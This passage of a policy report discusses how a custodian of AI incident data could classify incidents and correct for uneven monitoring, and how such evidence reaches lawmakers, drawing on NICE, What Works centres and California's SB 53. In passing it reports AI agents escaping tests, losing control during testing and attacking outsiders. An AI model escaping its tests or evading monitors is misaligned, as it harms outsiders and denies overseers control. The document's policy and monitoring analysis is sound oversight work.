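- The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme records what the system was for, the technology it used and the technical reason it failed. An analyst would need Anthropic's logs to fill in the last part.
- MIT's causal scheme asks whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. Anthropic says the model was only producing example content, so analysts could disagree about intent. They could also disagree about timing, because the model was already on sale but the event happened in a test.
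- The harm scheme from Georgetown's CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. A spam filter caught the tip, so one analyst might record no harm and another the risk of a misdirected investigation.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several classification schemes can be useful because they answer different questions. Conflicting legal definitions are a bigger problem, since they determine what a company must report. But comparing years or developers requires at least one scheme that covers every record. The AI Incident Database has not applied any of its schemes to all of its incidents.

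Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago, most incidents might now be classed as "other". If the custodian changes the categories, it has to reclassify old reports or lose the ability to compare new reports with them. The custodian also needs a rule for counting incidents. Anthropic's visa case could be one incident, because one model repeated one mistake, or 20, because the model submitted 20 applications. A custodian could record both numbers so that analysts can use the one that suits their question.

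Before relying on any classification scheme, a custodian should have two people label the same reports without seeing each other's labels. In the agent registry, a second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would independently agree.

### When the safest developer looks worst

Rates correct for how much a developer uses its agents, but not for how hard it looks for trouble. Suppose two developers each run agents for 10 million hours. The careful one has fewer incidents and a much better monitor:

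| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 300 |
| Share detected and reported | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 80 | 30 |
| Reported per million agent-hours | 8 | 3 |

The careful developer has a third as many incidents as the careless one but appears almost three times as dangerous. Customers, journalists or regulators who ranked companies by these figures would reward the careless developer for its poor monitor.

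To correct the figures, a regulator needs to know what share of incidents each developer catches. Testers could measure this by planting imitation incidents in each developer's systems, as they would to test auditors. If they planted 50 at each, and the careful developer reported 40 and the careless one five, the regulator could divide each developer's real reports by the share of imitations it caught. That would give an estimate of 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 real incidents at the first and 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 at the second. With only 50 imitations, these estimates are rough, with ranges of about 90 to 120 and 140 to 700, but the ranges do not overlap. The imitations would have to resemble real incidents, including subtle ones, or both companies would look more vigilant than they are.

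Who discovered each incident is a clue that is easier to gather. If victims or journalists discovered most of a developer's incidents, its monitoring is probably poor, but some outside discoveries are normal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

Each incident report should therefore record who noticed the event and how. Each developer should also regularly give the custodian its agent-hours by type of task, the share of those hours that it monitored, and the dates of any changes to its monitoring. Without those dates, an analyst might mistake a better monitor for a more dangerous model. A developer may not want competitors to know how many hours its agents run, but the custodian could calculate incident rates privately and publish only broad ranges. Until the custodian has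 these figures, it should publish counts by type of failure and avoid ranking developers.

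## Getting the evidence into policy decisions

Suppose a custodian counts last year's escapes and finds that shared credentials contributed to a third of them, at four developers. It publishes a careful report recommending a separate credential for each run. The legislators who could require this may never read the report, or may read it only after the vote. For decades, researchers in medicine, education and criminal justice have had their findings missed in this way, and some have studied why.

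### Why officials pass over good research

In 1979 Nathan Caplan, a social scientist who had helped interview 204 senior US federal officials, described researchers and policymakers as "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers earn their reputations by finding something new and stating its limits carefully. Officials often need a yes or no by a fixed date, and a long list of limits is little help to them. Frontier AI has a third community, the developers, who hold most of the data and have their own reasons to be cautious about what they publish.

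Bad timing alone can keep a finding from influencing policy. OpenAI and its outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026. California's legislature could pass bills only until 31 August, so it had five days to pass a law based on the 128 pages of reports. The next session begins in December, and Governor Newsom, who presented his plan for AI in November, leaves office in January.

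In *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014) collected 145 studies, mostly about health, and counted how many named each obstacle to policymakers' use of evidence. The most common was poor access to research (63 studies), followed by findings that were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable (54), bad timing or lack of opportunity (42), officials' weak research skills (26) and cost (25). In 98 studies, contact and collaboration between researchers and officials helped.

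These counts show which barriers people complain about, but removing those barriers may not change decisions. Most of the studies reported perceptions or experiences. Only 14 had documentary proof of how officials used evidence, and 11 had observed it. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and researchers whose work goes unread tend to suspect that nobody could find it. Only 26 studies named political, financial or other competing pressures as a barrier, which seems low.

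Better access also can't settle a conflict of values. Two legislators may both accept that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. One may conclude that the state must restrict such tests, while the other thinks the tests worked as intended and restrictions would help China. Further details of the cases may not change either legislator's mind. Officials may also have an incentive to wait for more evidence, because they may have to answer for the cost of an unnecessary precaution but can share the blame for a delay with everyone else who waited.

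Even when officials do use research, they may use it for something other than choosing a policy. The American sociologist Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven meanings of the phrase, which would look something like this for incident data:

- Knowledge-driven: Researchers invent a better way to monitor agents, and a regulator finds a use for it.
- Problem-solving: A regulator has to decide whether to suspend a type of test and looks up how often it has gone wrong.
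- Interactive: A legislator's aide picks up a finding while talking to engineers, lobbyists and police.
- Political: A senator who already opposes a company quotes the incident that makes it look worst.
- Tactical: A minister who wants to do nothing announces that a study is under way.
- Enlightenment: After several years of reports, legislators start to think of testing as dangerous in itself.
- Intellectual enterprise: Researchers and politicians both take up the subject because everyone else is talking about it.

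Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand problems than to find solutions. Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, thinks this indirect use is probably far more common than the direct use that bodies publishing recommendations usually have in mind. A custodian would therefore miss much of its influence if it counted only the recommendations officials adopted. But claims of indirect influence are hard to disprove, so a body that officials ignore could make them too.

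### Telling mayors what works

Two field studies recorded what officials did with research as well as what they thought of it. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a Brazilian association of municipalities that held a large training conference for newly elected mayors in late 2016. From a sample of 1,818 mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 and invited them by email and text message to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that had worked in several trials. In Peru, for example, a letter had raised compliance by 10 per cent. A local instructor presented the results without jargon, and the mayors took home a printed brief.

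Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81 per cent of them. In the group without invitations, 31.7 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, because the mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. They attributed the difference of 3.9 points to the 37.9 per cent of invited mayors who attended (about 334 of 881), which gives an effect of roughly 10.3 points among attendees. By that estimate, about 34 of them adopted the letters because they attended. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 21 points.

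The result is still encouraging for anyone who worries that politicians don't care about evidence. Mayors in their last permitted term were as likely to attend as those who could run again, so the hope of re-election was probably not the only motive. But reminder letters are cheap and offend hardly anyone. The mayors also heard about them from an organisation they trusted, and Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well.

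According to a footnote, the researchers later emailed a link to the same brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and relatively few clicked it. This matters most for a body that only publishes reports, because it too would rely on busy officials to open them on their own.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes and recorded how far each official's estimate moved. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though 28 per cent did not move at all. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by nearly enough. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. Under simple statistical assumptions, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior opinions, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.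 A custodian that prints "3 of 10" beside "300 of 1,000" should therefore state that the second figure is much more reliable, because some legislators may not notice.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied American cities that had helped to produce the evidence themselves, whereas the Brazilian mayors learned about other people's research. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with a unit of behavioural scientists. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one, but in most trials the city had sent no similar message before. On average, the tested messages raised the rate of the outcome the city wanted, such as payment, from about 15 to 17 per cent.

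Conditions for adoption were unusually good. City staff had helped to design the letters, lawyers had approved them, and the scientists had presented the results to city leaders. From March 2021 the researchers contacted every department to ask whether it still used the tested message. Cities had adopted it after 27 per cent of the trials:

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Tested message did worse than the alternative | 25% |
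| Tested message did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| Tested message did better, and chance is an unlikely explanation | 30% |
| City's contact person had left | 19% |
| City's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| City had not sent a similar letter before the trial (52 trials) | 12% |
| City already sent such a letter (21 trials) | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. The most important factor was whether the city already sent a letter that staff could reword. If it did, it already had a printing schedule and a person responsible for it. If the trial had introduced a new letter, someone had to arrange to send it again, and usually nobody did. The researchers asked academics and behavioural scientists to predict the gap between the two groups, and they expected 11 percentage points when the actual gap was 55.

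Cities did not choose at random which letters to create, so something else about those departments may explain part of the gap. But the researchers found the same pattern within single cities and for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so differences in budgets or competence are a less likely explanation. They estimate that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every version that worked.

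This study casts doubt on Oliver and colleagues' list of barriers, which puts access first. City staff had the results, and they recalled them correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered them. When the researchers asked city staff what would help them adopt successful versions, they ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. Access was an obstacle in Brazil, where many mayors had not heard about the research. Giving officials access to evidence is a first step, but somebody still has to make the change part of an organisation's routine.

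A custodian can get its findings into policy by attaching them to documents that somebody already has to revise. SB 53 requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks every year, and NIST revises its guidance on logs from time to time. A recommendation to give each agent run its own credential would fit into either as an extra paragraph, while a recommendation to create an inspectorate would need a budget, staff and someone to push for it.

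A custodian that wants a high adoption rate for its proposals may suggest only small additions to existing text. Such additions would not have fixed California's injury requirement, which kept the Hugging Face breach out of the state's reporting system, because that required a change in the law.

### NICE, the What Works centres and the Evidence Act

Governments have tried several ways to make officials take account of research. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether new drugs are good value for the health service in England, uses the most forceful one. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year in full health or two years at half of full health. If a drug costs £30,000 more than existing treatment and adds 1.2 QALYs, the extra cost is £30,000 ÷ 1.2 = £25,000 per QALY.

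When NICE appraises a drug, the manufacturer submits its evidence, independent academics check it, and a committee consults the public before it decides. If NICE recommends the drug, the health service must normally fund it within three months. Most of NICE's broader clinical guidelines are not legally binding in this way.

The legal duty is effective at releasing money, but doctors still have to prescribe the drug. Trevor Sheldon and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2004 that uptake of NICE's early guidance varied widely. Uptake was higher where the profession supported the guidance, the evidence was stable and there were no extra costs to cover.

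When an evidence body's recommendations are binding, its mistakes are binding too. Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the new drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had added 3.75 million quality-adjusted life years, but that the health service could have gained about 5 million by spending the same money on other care. The estimate depends on how much good that other care would have done, but it suggests that a rule doesn't necessarily improve matters just because a careful committee made it.

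NICE's method would suit a few questions about AI. A regulator could ask what a separate credential for each run costs and how many escapes it prevents, then issue a binding decision based on the answer. The regulator could not calculate the cost per catastrophe avoided when there have been no catastrophes, and a developer might replace the model before a committee finished its assessment.

Britain's other What Works centres, most of which joined a government-backed network from 2013, cover subjects such as policing, schools and local growth. They review research and publish their findings in plain language, but their advice is not binding. The best known, the Education Endowment Foundation, publishes a guide that rates teaching methods by cost, strength of evidence and months of extra progress. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of English school leaders said they used it.

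The foundation also tested whether sending research to schools helps pupils. In the Literacy Octopus project, more than 12,000 primary schools took part in trials of different ways to communicate literacy research, from posting printed summaries to offering events. The researchers found no improvement in pupils' results. This is the most direct evidence against having a custodian rely on mailing out reports, although some teachers may already have known what was in the summaries.

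An AI centre of this kind would be useful for routine lessons, such as how to write down a test's boundaries before it starts. Developers have commercial reasons to adopt advice that prevents embarrassing accidents, but much less reason to adopt advice that would delay a release.

The US Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 is meant to increase federal agencies' demand for research. Large agencies must appoint an evaluation officer and a chief data officer, publish the questions they need answered every four years, and plan their evaluations each year. The act does not require them to change policy in response to the findings. Agencies have filled the posts and produced the plans, but it is hard to find policies that changed as a result.

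The act also did not protect the research itself. In February 2025, the Trump administration cancelled 89 contracts, which it valued at $881 million, at the Department of Education's research institute.

| Institution | What its findings or the law require | Evidence of effect | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE drug appraisals | Health service must pay for recommended treatments | Strong for funding, uneven for doctors' practice | Specific safeguards with measurable results |
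| What Works centres | Nothing | Many readers, but no gain for pupils in trials of communicating research | Routine lessons that developers want anyway |
| Evidence Act | Agencies must appoint staff and publish research plans | Plans exist, but effect on policy is unclear | Deciding which questions to study before a crisis |

A custodian could borrow from each by asking legislators once a year which questions they expect to face, answering the ordinary ones in plain guidance, and reserving binding recommendations for cheap safeguards whose absence has contributed to several incidents. None of these routes is designed for a danger that appears suddenly and may never recur. The emergency notices and powers of suspension described earlier have to cover that case, on much weaker evidence than NICE would accept.

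### From the California report to SB 53

In California, an expert report on AI led quickly to a law, which is rare. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state. Their working group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out eight principles and took no position on any bill.

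They also had to decide what counts as evidence. Medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that, so they included simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. In the final version, they had to report that evidence of models helping novices with weapons, and of possible loss of control, had grown in just the three months since the draft.

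The report had most of the advantages that researchers usually lack. The governor had asked for it, so at least one decision-maker was waiting to read it, and it appeared while the legislature was in session. Legislators also had a bill ready to amend, like the cities with an existing letter. Senator Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January with whistleblower protections, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. After the final report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents.

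*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the amended bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". The act's findings mention the report by name, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president co-led the report, called SB 53 the first state bill on catastrophic AI risk to become law.

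| Principle in the report | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Publish information about safety practices | Adopted for large developers |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted, mainly for staff who handle critical risks |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Adopted for a short list of critical incidents |
| Let thresholds change with the technology | Partly adopted: a state department recommends changes and legislators decide |
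| Have outsiders verify companies' claims | Left out as a requirement; developers describe any outside assessments they use |
| Protect outside evaluators from legal threats | Left out |

The law's most important omission was outside verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party assessments, which the California Assembly analysis of that version presented as a way to carry out the working group's advice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the warning in the working group's report that "transparency alone is insufficient". Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stricter rules, but the quotation is fair. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the state both to rely on companies' expertise and to check their claims, and the law adopted much more of the first idea than the second.

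The loss of the attorney general's power to update definitions matters because AI changes quickly. A custodian that found a definition out of date in September might wait a year for the legislature to correct it.

It is difficult to know how much of SB 53 to credit to the report, because the vetoed bill had already contained incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits. The report's main contribution was probably to give Newsom a respectable basis for signing some of these measures into law. In Weiss's terms, this was political use as well as enlightenment, and there is nothing improper about it. A custodian should therefore expect legislators to take the parts of its advice that they can pass. It should say when one recommendation depends on another, so that a legislator who drops the checks knows how far the remaining disclosures can be relied on.

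### Should rules wait for evidence?

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected to regulation that was not informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. This view is common among developers and their investors, and some academics share it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make a danger impossible to control.

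Critics sometimes underrate the case for waiting, because early rules often target the wrong thing and then stay in place. Lawmakers chose to identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them when developers made most of their progress by training larger models. By 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, developers were also getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, and needed less computing power to build an equally capable model. Thresholds set in law do not fall automatically to reflect these changes.

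They also advise policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older technology already allows. If a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find, a rule against it imposes a burden and prevents little harm. Someone has to measure the added danger first, which takes time.

On the other side, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They want the first aim of regulation to be helping people find and study risks. The usual historical example is the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research while denying the harm. Bommasani and colleagues add the oil industry, whose internal documents discussed climate change long before governments acted. They stress that they are not accusing AI companies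 of the same motives, and that many of them have called for transparency.

Requiring strong proof before regulating would reward silence even if every developer were honest. In June 2026, a legislator who asked for proof that agents escape from tests and attack outsiders would have found very little, because much of the best evidence was in OpenAI's logs and nobody had understood it. If California had promised to regulate only after such proof appeared, a developer could have avoided regulation by not reading its logs, and any company that searched its logs and published what it found would have brought the rules on itself.

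Waiting for harm is an even worse policy for the largest dangers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. Opponents can fairly reply that physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands a future AI model, so predictions about AI deserve less confidence. That is a reason to give these predictions little weight and test them where possible, but not to ignore them.

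Much of the dispute disappears if the standard of proof depends on a rule's cost and how easily a government could undo it. Suppose a requirement for separate credentials would cost the industry $10 million a year, and regulators think it has a 5 per cent chance each year of preventing a $400 million incident. The expected benefit is $20 million a year, so the rule is worth having, even though in most years it would appear to have prevented nothing. If the true chance is only 1 per cent, the expected benefit falls to $4 million a year, which is $6 million less than the rule costs.

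A regulator who can't tell whether a figure is 5 per cent or 1 per cent could impose the requirement for two years and make developers report what happens. NICE has a similar arrangement for promising drugs with uncertain evidence, in which the health service pays for them for a limited period while researchers collect more data, and NICE then decides again. For AI, the law should extend the temporary rule automatically if developers fail to supply the data, because otherwise they could end the rule by withholding it.

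Duties to keep logs and report incidents should need the least proof, because they impose a fairly small burden and produce the evidence that both sides say they want. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating information for later policy. The law generated less information in its first year than it could have, because its definition of an incident excluded the Hugging Face breach. Banning a whole class of models would impose a far larger burden and should need much stronger evidence.

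Whistleblower protection can reduce the remaining uncertainty. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage observes that the stronger the protection, the more an outsider can infer from an absence of complaints. If engineers can safely report a concealed escape and none do, a legislator has some reason to believe that no flagrant one occurred. Without protection, the legislator can infer almost nothing from their silence.

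### Making officials answer

A custodian should publish on dates fixed a year ahead and issue urgent warnings in between. If the date is flexible, a minister can ask for a delay until after a vote, and readers will wonder why a report came out when it did. Regular reports also give the offices that receive them a reason to set aside staff, which the American cities lacked for their new letters. If there is little to report in a quarter, the custodian should still publish a short report.

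The annual report should be published when policymakers can use it. California's legislators normally have to introduce bills by the second half of February. A report in the first week of January would give them about six weeks, but if it came out in March, they would mostly have to wait until the following year or amend an existing bill. Even January would be late for the White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due in early February 2027.

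Each recommendation should name an official who must publicly accept it and give a date for acting on it, or reject it and give a reason. Britain has a similar requirement for climate policy. The Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, reports to Parliament on the government's progress every summer, and the government must respond by 15 October. For AI incidents, the law could allow 30 days for a flaw that agents are still exploiting and 90 days for anything else, which is how long the US transportation secretary has to answer the NTSB.

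A duty to reply brings the question to someone senior. That could matter, because American city employees thought having their leaders make an issue a priority would help them more than better evidence would. But the duty can't force anyone to act, and a department can fill its reply with pleasant generalities. The custodian could discourage empty replies by publishing its judgement of each one and sending these judgements to the legislators who set the department's budget.

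The custodian also needs analysts who know both the data and the policy calendar. They would keep a list of upcoming decisions, find out what each official needs to know, and brief the official's staff in person a few weeks beforehand. The Brazilian experiment suggests this would reach people an emailed report would not. Each analyst should know at least two people in every important office, since the American cities were less likely to adopt a change after their contact person left.

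Analysts in close contact with policymakers may soften bad news to stay welcome. Oliver and colleagues found studies in which policymakers valued researchers more if the researchers were clearly non-partisan. The custodian could give government and opposition the same briefing, then publish the slides with confidential details removed.

It would be hard to prove that such briefings worked. If 30 per cent of offices would adopt a recommendation without a briefing and 40 per cent would with one, a randomised trial would need about 350 offices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and there are only 50 states. The custodian could more realistically check whether officials remember a finding correctly three months later, and record which findings they mention in their decisions.

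Protection from political control has to cover money, publication and jobs. The Education Endowment Foundation received £125 million from the government when it started in 2011, so ministers could not threaten to withhold the money each year. In 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped letting ministers see its figures the day before everyone else. A custodian of incident data could have the same rule, with an exception for details that officials need in an emergency. The custodian's head should serve a fixed term and be removable only for misconduct, though recent dismissals in the United States show that legal protection may not hold.

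Elected politicians should still decide how much risk to accept. NICE long judged most drugs against a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it to between £25,000 and £35,000, as part of a deal on medicines with the United States. Some health economists objected that the change would take money from more effective care. Whatever the decision's merits, how much the public should pay for a year of healthy life is a political question, and voters could see who had decided it. Likewise, a minister should be free to say in a published reply that one escape per million agent-hours is acceptable, but should have no power to change how the custodian counts escapes.
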